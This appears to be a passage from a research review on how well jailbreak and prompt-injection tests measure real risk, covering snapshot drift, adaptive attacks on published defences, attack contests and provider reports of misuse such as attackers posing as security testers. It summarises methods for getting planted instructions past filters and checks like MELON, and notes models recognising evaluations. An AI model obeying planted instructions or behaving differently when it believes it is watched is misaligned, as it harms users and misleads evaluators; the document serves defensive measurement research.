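Two of the four rates rose, which suggests that updates don't generally stop old prompts from working. The two newer models with higher rates also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. Developers may have trained them to refuse fewer legitimate requests and also made them more willing to answer harmful ones. These prompts were also not famous jailbreaks like AIM, which a provider could easily find and train against.

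The sizes of these changes are uncertain. Seventeen people rated the earlier models and 12 rated the later ones, so some of the difference may come from stricter or more lenient raters. Ford and colleagues use a statistical model that allows for differences between raters. Its standard errors are about four times larger for comparisons between the two phases than for comparisons within the first, but they still find GPT-5's responses more harmful than GPT-4o's on prompts with an image. On text-only prompts, they estimate that GPT-5's responses are less harmful.

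The paper also gives two sets of rates for the earlier models. GPT-4o's rate on text-only prompts is 30% in the appendix, the source of the table above, but 4.3% in the main text. GPT-5's rate is 26%, so it is either slightly less vulnerable to text-only attacks than GPT-4o or about six times as vulnerable, depending on which figure is right. The paper names the models without giving dated snapshots, so other researchers cannot easily check the figures.

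### What "GPT-4" leaves out

Readers can't account for a model update unless they know which version a paper tested. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers for a model identifier, a snapshot or commit ID, and, where relevant, the quantisation level. They found that 53 did not identify the model precisely, and another nine left out details for part of the work.

Evertz and colleagues tested how much an unspecified model version could matter by reimplementing a published method for detecting waves of hateful posts on social media. The original paper said it had used GPT-4, so they tried three versions that a reader might take this to mean. A June 2023 snapshot classified 88.7% of the posts correctly, a January 2024 preview 77.2%, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, 82.5%.

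The published percentages are consistent with a test of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful. If so, the June 2023 snapshot correctly flagged 128 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 19 others, while the January 2024 version correctly flagged 64 and wrongly flagged three. The later models seem to have applied a narrower definition of hate. For example, GPT-4.1 described one abusive post as toxic but not hateful because it did not incite violence or hatred. Evertz and colleagues expect that a more tailored prompt could reduce the difference.

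This experiment shows that "GPT-4", used loosely, can refer to detectors that behave very differently, one of which misses at least twice as many hateful posts as another. It does not show one model changing under a fixed name, because GPT-4.1 is a separately named model, and Evertz and colleagues list the January 2024 version under GPT-4 Turbo in another experiment.

Their jailbreak experiment compares snapshots more directly. They put a secret key in the model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, spread evenly over 16 kinds of attack. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.63% of attempts succeeded on the November 2023 snapshot and 16.11% on the January 2024 snapshot. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 9 to 14 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also found the November snapshot more resistant, using different attacks and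 requests, so the result has in effect replicated.

For GPT-4, the success rate was 9.56% on the March 2023 snapshot and 8.05% on the June one. With 1,000 attempts on each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0956 × 0.9044 ÷ 1,000 + 0.0805 × 0.9195 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0127

The difference of 1.5 points is about 1.2 standard errors. If the snapshots were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly a quarter of the time. The three snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo, at 1.8% to 2.3%, are also too close to tell apart. The attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 1.01% to 0.10% between May and August 2024, or from about ten successes to one. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large.

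Leaving out the snapshot would therefore matter a lot for GPT-3.5 Turbo and very little for GPT-4, at least on this test. These calculations cover only the chance variation from repeating the same 16 kinds of attack. Other attacks might reveal a difference between the GPT-4 snapshots, as AIM did when Chen and colleagues tried it on versions from the same two months.

### Precision and packaging

Evertz and colleagues ran the same test on open-weight models at different levels of quantisation, from 2 bits per parameter (the least precise) to 8, and also unquantised. They got the models through Ollama, a program for running models, and from TheBloke, a publisher of quantised copies. The attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages, were:

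| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 5-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 70% | 41% | 15% | 19% | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67% | 70% | 58% | 62% | 61% | 63% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 2% | 8% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 14% | 17% | 30% | 26% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 11% | 10% | 21% |

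Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable. CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit this pattern, but Llama 2 from Ollama had its lowest attack success rate at 2 bits. A badly degraded model might fail to repeat the secret key even when an attack gets past its instructions, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

The source of the files can matter as much as the number of bits. At 8 bits, the success rate on CodeLlama was 14% with Ollama's copy and 63% with TheBloke's. The unquantised versions were almost equal, at 18% and 19%, so the difference probably came from how the files were packaged. The two copies may have used different chat templates or default settings, for example. If so, "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" does not fully describe the model the researchers tested.

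Some of the cells also seem to rest on less data than the paper reports. All seven percentages for TheBloke's CodeLlama, which are given to two decimal places, match a whole number of successes out of 98 (67.35%, for example, is 66 out of 98), and none is possible with exactly 1,000 attempts. If there were about 98 attempts per cell, the margin of error would be around 10 percentage points, and the rises and falls between 2 and 8 bits could be chance. The gap between about 60% and 19% would still be far too large to be chance.

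Providers of hosted models can make the same kinds of changes to save money or speed up responses. The table does not show that they do, or that a large commercial model would be affected the way these small ones were. But if a provider lowered a model's precision, the model's success rates could change while its dated identifier stayed the same.

### When the model is gone

Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. The ranking was unstable for statistical reasons, and it also became impossible to repeat because the commercial service Sarkar used withdrew four of the models within ten weeks of the measurements.

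All eight were open-weight models, so another team could still download their parameters and run them elsewhere after this service retired them, but it would have to guess the service's precision and settings. If only the developer held a model's parameters, other teams could not run it once the developer withdrew it.

A ninth model, from DeepSeek, had returned no usable results, and Sarkar at first concluded that it was "structurally inaccessible". A later review suggested that Sarkar's own software had probably stopped waiting too soon. By then the model had been retired, so Sarkar could not establish the cause and withdrew the claim. Model retirements also left only four models in both the original experiment and a follow-up on unmarked prompts, too few to determine whether the ranking had changed.

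A team can reduce the risk of losing a result to a model update by saving every response, so that later researchers can recount the successes, apply a better judge or look for software errors after the model is no longer available. But saved responses cannot show how the model would have responded to a new attack.

### An old attack and a new model

Updates can distort comparisons even when every measurement is correct. Suppose a published attack succeeded on 40 of 100 requests against an old snapshot of a model. A year later, another team tests a new attack against the current snapshot, succeeds on 55 of the same 100 requests, and reports an improvement of 15 percentage points.

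It then reruns the old attack on the current snapshot and succeeds on only 25 requests. On that snapshot, the new attack is ahead by 30 points, not 15. The update made the old attack 15 points less effective and hid half of the new attack's advantage:

55 − 40 = (55 − 25) + (25 − 40) = 30 − 15

An update can also exaggerate an advantage. If the old attack had succeeded on 50 requests on the new snapshot, the real lead would have been 5 points. Based on the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, if one paper had tested the November 2023 snapshot and another the January 2024 one, the same attacks would have looked more than three times as successful in the second paper.

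The 30-point lead applies only to the new snapshot. The new attack might have succeeded on 42 requests against the old snapshot, in which case the two attacks were about equally good before the update. To find out, the team would have to test the new attack on the old snapshot, which is impossible if the provider has retired that snapshot.

Rerunning the old attack may not be entirely fair either, because the provider has had a year to train its model against the published wording, while the new attack has faced no such response. This matters to a researcher who wants to know which idea is better, but not to a bank that wants to know which attacks work now. If the old attack involves a search, the team should rerun the search on the new snapshot, not just resend the prompts it found a year ago.

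### Detecting changes that nobody announces

Liu and colleagues say that OpenAI informs users of model updates by email but makes some without notice. After the switch in February 2024, Liu's and Chu's teams both saw small fluctuations on a GPT-3.5 snapshot whose identifier stayed the same. Both teams suspected further updates but had no direct evidence.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. On GPT-4, whose identifier also stayed the same, Chu and colleagues saw minor declines for only two attacks. Their main results show a spread of 5 percentage points for each of those attacks, so a minor decline could be ordinary variation. They also used GPT-4 as the judge, and if the provider changed the judge, the results would change even if the target model stayed the same. Chu and colleagues mention changes in the service's status as another possible cause.

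Researchers can look for hidden changes by sending a fixed set of prompts, called a probe set, at regular intervals. They first need to know how much the answers vary when the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June 2023 snapshots. When they ran the survey twice on each snapshot, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for March and 7.0% for June. Most of the 27% was therefore a real difference between the snapshots.

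An average score can hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical examination fell by only about 4 percentage points between the two snapshots, but 12% of its answers changed, some from wrong to right. Researchers who keep the individual answers can detect these changes.

A probe set can detect only changes that affect the answers to its prompts. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to run every attack each week, so they monitored classification alone. Their results show the weakness of this approach, because the GPT-3.5 snapshot that was worst at classification was best at resisting jailbreaks. A provider might also train on a public probe set, which would keep the answers stable while the rest of the model changed.

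Black-box fingerprinting, which uses only the model's outputs, is more sensitive. The tester picks prompts to which the model gives varying answers, such as a request for a random number, and collects many responses on each date. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution. If a model answered 7 half of the time in March and 60% of the time in April, about 390 responses in each month would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. This sample size calculation is the same as for comparing two attacks.

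Researchers can use fingerprinting to detect that something has changed, but not to determine whether the change matters for security. New hardware or lower precision might change which numbers the model chooses without affecting its refusals. A new filter that blocks only harmful requests would stop most attacks, yet the numbers would stay the same. A provider might also serve slightly different versions to different customers, so two researchers could get different fingerprints on the same day.

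If a test finds no difference, researchers can still calculate how large a change it might have missed. When 300 fixed probes all give the same result on both dates, the 3 ÷ n rule puts the share of similar prompts whose results have changed at no more than about 1%. When responses are random, the confidence interval for the difference serves the same purpose. The two GPT-4 snapshots that Evertz and colleagues tested differed by 1.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to +4. The data are consistent both with no change and with the March snapshot being 4 points more vulnerable than the June one.

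For an attack that succeeds about half of the time, researchers need roughly 770 independent requests on each of two dates to measure the change in its success rate with a margin of error of 5 points. The result applies only to requests like those they sent and to the dates on which they sent them. For example, weekly tests on Mondays would miss a filter that a provider added on Tuesday and removed on Thursday.

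### What survives a patch

A provider may block an attack soon after researchers publish it. The finding is still true of the model they tested, and may be the reason for the fix. If the researchers recorded the exact model, date, prompt and response, they still have evidence that the model could produce harmful output, but nobody can reproduce the result on the patched model.

The attack's success rate is still correct for the snapshot that the researchers tested, but it becomes misleading when later papers quote it as a fact about the product. AIM succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-4 in March 2023, but three months later that rate was a poor guide to the risk from the attack.

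Rankings of attacks are less likely to survive an update, because updates affect some attacks more than others. In Chu and colleagues' main results for GPT-3.5, AIM succeeded on 99% of requests and PAIR on 62%. After the February switch, the public jailbreak prompts, including AIM, mostly stopped working, while PAIR's success rate held fairly steady. A reader who then chose between the two using the published table would have picked the less effective attack.

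A provider can patch a prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. AIM works by giving the model a role in a story, and a model that has learned to recognise AIM's wording may still comply when given a different story. Researchers would have to test new stories to find out whether it does. The original paper therefore keeps some value as a description of a type of weakness, even after its prompt has stopped working.

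### What would settle how much updates matter

Most of the evidence comes from a few OpenAI models released in 2023 and 2024, and the more recent comparison by Ford and colleagues changed its raters between phases. A better study would run about 400 requests, with a mixture of fixed and searching attacks, on every snapshot that the main providers still serve, all within a few days. Differences between snapshots would show how much announced updates matter, because the requests, attacks and testing period would be the same.

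The team would then repeat the test every month on the same dated identifiers, and on a stored open-weight model as a control. If the results changed for a hosted model but not for the stored one, the provider had probably changed something. The team would save all the responses and score them together at the end with one stored judge, so that a change in the judge could not look like a change in the models.

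Papers that leave out the model version would still be useful for judging large effects if snapshots typically differed by only one or two points, as GPT-4's did in the secret-key test. But if differences of 10 points or more were common, like the one between the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots, success rates from different papers would not be comparable unless someone had rerun the older attack. Providers could answer the question about unannounced changes with much less work by publishing a dated log of every change to each model, its filters and its serving software.

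## Whether fixed prompt templates predict what real attackers achieve

Rerunning a published template on the current model snapshot gives an up-to-date success rate, but only for one wording, and people who attack live systems can word their attacks however they like. Whether that rate predicts their success depends on what else the template holds constant and on what the attackers want.

### What a template holds constant

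Some real attackers target a system built on a model. For example, a thief might email malicious instructions to a company whose assistant reads the staff's mail, usually without being able to see the assistant's replies. Other attackers use a model as a tool against somebody else, like a fraudster who asks a chatbot to write phishing messages. The fraudster sees every reply and can argue with the chatbot, but the provider can also see what the fraudster is doing and close the account.

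| | Typical template test | Attacking a system built on a model | Using a model as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | One wording, with each request inserted unchanged | Made to resemble the victim's usual emails, web pages or code | Reworded after each refusal |
| Turns | One message | One planted text, or several that work together | A long conversation, or many separate ones |
| Language | Usually English | Any language or encoding the model can read | Any language the model can read |
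| Goal | A harmful request from a list | An action, such as sending out a private file | A finished product, such as working malware |
| Feedback | None | Often only whether the attack worked | The model's full replies |
| Tools | None | Those connected to the victim's system | Other models and ordinary hacking software |
| Time | One response | Until somebody notices | Until the provider closes the account, and then on a new one |

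Rando and colleagues note that many successful attacks rely on personas, long conversations or social engineering, all of which are hard for a program to optimise. A single-message template leaves out most of these tactics.

Studies that test models as security tools can have a similar problem, because researchers often give every model the same instruction. Evertz and colleagues found what they call prompt sensitivity in 23 of the 72 papers they reviewed. It was present throughout 13 papers, present in part of five, and likely present in another five. Only five of the 23 discussed it. The category also includes instructions too vague for the task, so fewer than 23 papers may have used one instruction for every model. Where researchers do use one instruction throughout, a ranking of detectors partly reflects which model the instruction suits. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites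 work by Xu and colleagues (2024) reporting that jailbreak results also vary with the template.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

The best evidence on attackers who change their wording comes from the attacks by Nasr and colleagues on 12 published defences. Three add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the boundary between the user's instructions and outside material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

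Nasr and colleagues used four adaptive methods, each of which repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result, and keeps and revises the best attempts. The first calculates changes to the attack from the model's internal workings. The second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success. In the third, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per case. The fourth relies on people. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

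Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate was originally 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle email, calendars and messages. The search method raised it to 96%. Data Sentinel had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker made the model perform the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The trained attacker also succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

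For the other seven defences, Nasr and colleagues give results for a fixed template and for the search method on the same models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Type | Fixed template | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Added text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
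| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

The template's results were badly misleading for PIGuard and MELON. But they correctly indicated that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor were weak, since these defences barely lowered the template's success rate from the 30% it achieved with no defence. A fixed test can therefore expose a useless defence, provided the template works on the undefended model.

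On GPT-5 Mini, the template's success rate was 0% with or without a defence. The search method succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model and in 47% to 81% with a defence. A developer who tested a new defence on GPT-5 Mini with this template could have reported perfect protection even if the defence did nothing.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a failed attack reveals. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack works if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it works if the system is acceptably safe. The evidence from n independent failures, in bits, is

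n × |log₂((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))|

If q₁ and q₀ are equal, as with the template on GPT-5 Mini, any number of failed attacks gives zero bits of evidence. If a hypothetical attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failure gives 3.17 bits. A hypothetical benchmark whose prompts succeed 0.1% of the time on an unsafe system and 0.05% on a safe one would need about 4,400 failures to give as much evidence.

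The template's success rate was 0% in 12 of the 32 combinations of four models with one of seven defences or none. In those 12, the adaptive search method's success rate ranged from 47% to 89% and averaged 69%, compared with 93% in the other 20. A template score of 0% was therefore a sign of somewhat greater resistance, although GPT-5 Mini alone accounts for eight of the 12. It still underestimated the search method's success rate by at least 47 percentage points.

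### Why a defence passes one test and fails the other

Fixed attacks often openly tell the model to do something other than the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching counters this by reminding the model what the user asked for. The successful adaptive attacks presented the attacker's action as a step the model had to complete before the user's task. The reminder doesn't help against these attacks, because the action appears to be part of doing what the user asked.

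Filters also struggle with planted instructions that read like office procedures. Such instructions have little in common with the known attacks on which developers train filters, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block ordinary emails. PIGuard resisted the search best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks with it, down from 74%.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON blocks it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about this check, because it happened to find attacks that worked only in the first run. An attacker that knew how MELON worked raised the rate to 95% by writing instructions that applied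 only during the user's real task. A fixed template written before MELON existed could not have tested this weakness.

The adaptive attackers also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. After every attempt, the search method received the filter's confidence score, which a thief emailing a company would never see. It was also allowed 800 queries, but it rarely needed them all. Where it succeeded, the first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

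### What contests add

In the human part of the experiment, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their attacks. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, the human result combines the attempts of hundreds of people. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

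The scoring and prizes also gave contestants who had already succeeded a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of their attacks, which a criminal would not have. A success scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the attack, and the shortest successful attack in each challenge won $200. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. This difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted an attack that worked, rather than any help from the filter.

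A larger contest put attackers in a position closer to an outsider's. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant with 461,640 submissions, 208,095 of them unique. Contestants could not see the assistant's replies, but they knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt which stages had worked. Failed attempts carried no penalty. To win, a contestant had to write an email that reached the model, avoided detection and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

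In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 submissions passed every stage. About 19% of the emails that the defences detected made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Attacks that command the model more forcefully seem to be easier to detect. In a template test without a filter, these attacks would score higher, even though a filter would catch many of them in real use.

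However, the 1% is weak evidence of whether a determined attacker would get through. On the level where the assistant also had to send out a figure from another email, with GPT-4o mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text filter, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Successful teams failed an average of 89 times before they first beat the text filter, and 506 times before they first beat a language model that judged each email. These averages leave out the teams that gave up, so a typical attacker would need more attempts.

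The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o mini. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, report that combining filters did not stop their attacks. The difference in feedback may explain this, since the contestants never saw a filter's confidence score. The second phase also had different defences and fewer submissions. A company whose attackers get no feedback may be safer than either experiment suggests, unless someone builds a copy of its system to practise on.

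Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks from the contest on models that were not in it. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 Mini and 32% on Meta SecAlign, which had let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks. They counted any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success. Only about 11% of the original submissions had achieved even that, so the replayed attacks were presumably selected from the stronger ones. The 47% is not a typical contestant's success rate, but it is strong evidence that earlier benchmarks missed important attacks.

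Contestants were trying to send one harmless message. They did not have to profit from it, hide their identities or worry about arrest. Public contests probably attract more skilled people than most frauds do, but perhaps fewer than a well-funded intelligence service employs.

### Jailbreaks from experts and from the internet

Templates can also come from people who attacked real safeguards. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. Most came from experienced testers, some of whom had submitted their attacks to Anthropic's bug bounty programme and others of whom worked with the British and American government AI safety institutes. The rest came from academic papers. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the request with a cipher. The researchers applied every jailbreak as a fixed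 template, so the test used the experts' wording but not their ability to revise it.

The study mainly measured how well a jailbroken model still answers science questions. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. As models improve, jailbreaks degrade their answers less, so a success rate is less likely to overstate what an attacker gains.

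Zhu and colleagues also tested each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests to see whether Anthropic's current filter would block the exchange. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. One prompt injection avoided the filter on 84% of requests for two of the three models tested, but reduced the model's performance by 10% to 14%. Some complex ciphers avoided it on 52% to 92% of requests, but reduced performance by about a third. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which a program searches for text that the filter accepts, succeeded often with little loss of performance. It avoided the filter on 92% to 100% of requests and reduced performance by less than 5%. With 25 requests, a rate of 92% has a confidence interval of about 74% to 99%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference from most of the other jailbreaks is clear. The failed templates were probably blocked partly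 because Anthropic had already seen many of them. A developer who tested the filter only with those templates could have concluded that it was nearly impenetrable.

Hobbyists have produced much larger collections. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. The study also identified 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for over 100 days, but a researcher who downloads the collection gets only fixed wordings.

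Collections of publicly posted jailbreak prompts probably contain too many popular tricks and too few valuable ones. People post prompts that worked or amused them, and seldom post failures. Many wanted to see what a chatbot would say without its rules, rather than to commit fraud. Anyone who makes money from a jailbreak has good reason to keep it private, because publishing it helps the provider block it.

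### What caught attackers did

Reports from model providers describe attackers with real targets. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a handful. Its operators told the model that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although the model's output sometimes included passwords that did not work.

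Few jailbreak datasets would capture a campaign like GTG-1002. Their items are harmful requests, and a judge decides whether the model complied with each one. Most of GTG-1002's requests were ones a legitimate security tester might make, so a model could refuse every item in AdvBench and still help with such a campaign.

Other reports describe similar methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Russian-speaking malware developers who asked for harmless-looking components after their requests for malicious programs were refused. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a user linked to China who was refused help by Gemini, then got help after saying they were taking part in a hacking competition. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them.

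These attackers used the model as a tool and adapted when it refused, but attackers did not always do so. Google's earlier report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), found that government-backed groups had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini with little or no modification, and had failed. The success rate of a public template on the live service would have predicted their results well.

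These reports cover only the people whom a provider caught. They would miss a careful attacker whose requests looked legitimate, and anyone who ran an open-weight model privately. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they benefit from appearing vigilant. Above all, the reports do not give the number of comparable attempts that failed or went unnoticed, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. They are good evidence of what attackers can do and which methods they have used, but not of how common either is.

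### What prompt injection benchmarks cover

Researchers can compare documented attacks with benchmarks by listing the properties of each. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, define nine properties of a prompt injection, each with two values:

| Property | Common in benchmarks, or simpler to build | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One the system treats as untrusted | One the system trusts |
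| Number of planted texts | One | Several that work together |
| Visibility | The user can see the text | The text is hidden |
| Readability | Plain language | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | Always active | Active only in some circumstances |
| Lasting effect | None | Changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Target | The agent's choice of actions | Only the content of its actions or answers |
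| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as normal |

Six publicly documented attacks on real products show how much these properties vary. In one, a document about Albert Einstein made Microsoft 365 Copilot complete the requested summary and then ask the user whether it was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory, where it could influence later conversations. Another attack used two web pages to make Devin, a programming agent, expose its files to the internet. The first page made Devin share the files locally, and the second made that connection public. A filter that checked each page separately could miss the danger. All six are demonstrations, so they show what is possible, not what criminals usually do.

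Chang and colleagues then classified nine benchmarks. Most tests used a single, visible, plainly worded text that was always active and had no lasting effect. Nine two-valued properties form 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 combinations in total. Nineteen of these appeared in none of the benchmarks, including 15 of the 36 that pair two less common values. This measure is generous, because it counts a combination as covered if any benchmark contains one example of it.

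LLMail-Inject has 208,095 unique attacks but only four basic scenarios. The wording of the attacks varies greatly, but their purpose varies very little. More submissions would not have shown how the assistant handles an instruction that stays dormant in its memory for a week.

To see whether the gaps matter, the researchers took 40 cases from AgentDojo and had a language model rewrite each one. The new versions acted only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new one. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, none of the 40 original attacks succeeded, while seven of the rewritten ones did. If both versions were equally likely to succeed, all seven differences would go the same way only about one time in 64. With MELON, eight of the rewritten attacks succeeded, and with CaMeL, which separates the agent's planning from untrusted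 material, one did.

The rewritten attacks were also fixed, and nobody revised them after seeing how the model responded. A fixed test can apparently find weaknesses if it covers conditions that earlier tests neglected. Some of the increase may have come from the choice of goals, though, since changing a detail in an answer may be easier than making an agent perform an extra action. The experiment also doesn't show how often attackers use these conditions, so a combination missing from earlier tests is worth testing, but its absence doesn't show how dangerous it is.

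A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, and people scored 0.92. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit. Famous templates should be especially easy to recognise. If a model is more cautious in tests, template results will make it look more resistant to attack than it is in real use. Kaur argues that adding more tests of the same kind cannot fix this, because the model's better behaviour affects all of them. Neither the 0.83 score nor the 13% figure shows how much recognising a test changes an attack success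 rate.

### When a template overstates the danger

Many template tests send requests to a model on its own, while real attackers face a deployed service that may also have filters. The difference can be large. Most of the 28 expert jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's filter, and the government-backed groups that tried public jailbreaks on Gemini also had little success.

Limits on attempts also affect what attackers achieve. Suppose an attack on an email assistant works once in 90 tries, roughly as often as the LLMail-Inject teams beat the text filter. A filter flags half of the emails, and the company blocks a sender after the third flag. The attacker then gets about six tries per address, with a roughly 7% chance of success, and would need about 15 addresses on average to succeed once. Needing that many addresses is a real obstacle for someone targeting thousands of companies by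 hand, but a small one for a group that can create addresses automatically.

Account bans work similarly against people who use a model as a tool, but only if the provider notices those people. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them, but the group had already broken into some of its targets. A pretext that looks legitimate both gets past the model's refusals and delays the ban, so bans are slowest to stop the attackers who are most likely to succeed.

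A jailbreak's high success rate may also matter little, because it measures only one route to the attacker's goal and another may be easier. Somebody who wants a phishing email can ask for an ordinary message about an unpaid invoice and add the malicious link later. With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the refusals by further training, which Rando and colleagues list among the stronger attacks now available. GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools.

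A template's success rate can therefore be too low or too high, depending on the attacker. It usually underestimates what a well-funded group can achieve by practising on a copy of the system, but it may greatly overestimate the success of somebody who copies a prompt from a forum and tries it on a major provider's chatbot. An average over both would be inaccurate for each, so a company needs to decide which kind of attacker it is preparing for before it can use the figure.

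### What would settle the question

Kaur applies the usual standard for indirect measures to safety tests: an indirect measure supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. In medicine, for example, lower blood pressure is an indirect measure of whether a drug prevents strokes. Checking prompt templates against this standard means recording their success rates in advance and comparing them with what attackers later achieve on live systems.

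A provider could test whether templates predict real misuse by comparing, say, 20 versions of its service that differ in model or filter. It would run the same templates on each version before release. After release, investigators would examine a random sample of conversations, including ones that no filter had flagged, and estimate how often attempts at misuse succeeded. If the versions that best resisted the templates also best resisted real misuse, the templates would be useful for choosing between defences, even if none of their success rates matched those in real use.

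Twenty versions would give only a rough answer. With an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so templates could be almost useless as predictors or quite good. More conversations per version would not narrow the interval much, because the correlation is calculated across versions. Attackers may also move to a weaker rival when a service improves, which would change the mix of people making the attempts. Releasing two versions at the same time to randomly chosen accounts would reduce that problem.

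No published study appears to have compared how systems score on fixed templates with what real attackers achieve against them. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues come closest, since they tested a fixed template and an adaptive attack on the same defences, but both tests were done in a laboratory. The providers' threat reports describe real attackers but don't include the same systems' earlier scores on templates. Providers hold both kinds of data, so they could make the comparison without running any new attacks.

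## Whether one study can be both repeatable and realistic

A team outside the providers has no access to their records, so it has to decide for itself what to test. It can save an open-weight model and a fixed set of requests so that another team can rerun the test in five years, but that test leaves out the bank's filters and any attacker who changes the wording. Paying skilled people to attack the bank's live chatbot is closer to practice, but nobody can keep the chatbot or the attackers the same for a later test.

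Publishing a test's prompts creates another conflict. Other researchers need the prompts to repeat the test, and JailbreakBench requires open release from anyone submitting results. Maple and colleagues object that developers can train on open prompts and tune their models to satisfy an open judge, which improves scores without making the models more robust. They cite BenchRisk, a 2025 study that found near-zero longevity in most public benchmarks.

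These conflicts are less severe than they look, because a second team can repeat different parts of a study. It can count saved responses again, rerun a stored model, or follow the same procedure against a new target, even a model released years later.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shared set of requests | Chance error, and teams choosing different subsets | More model calls. Any bias in the source remains, and developers can train on the set. |
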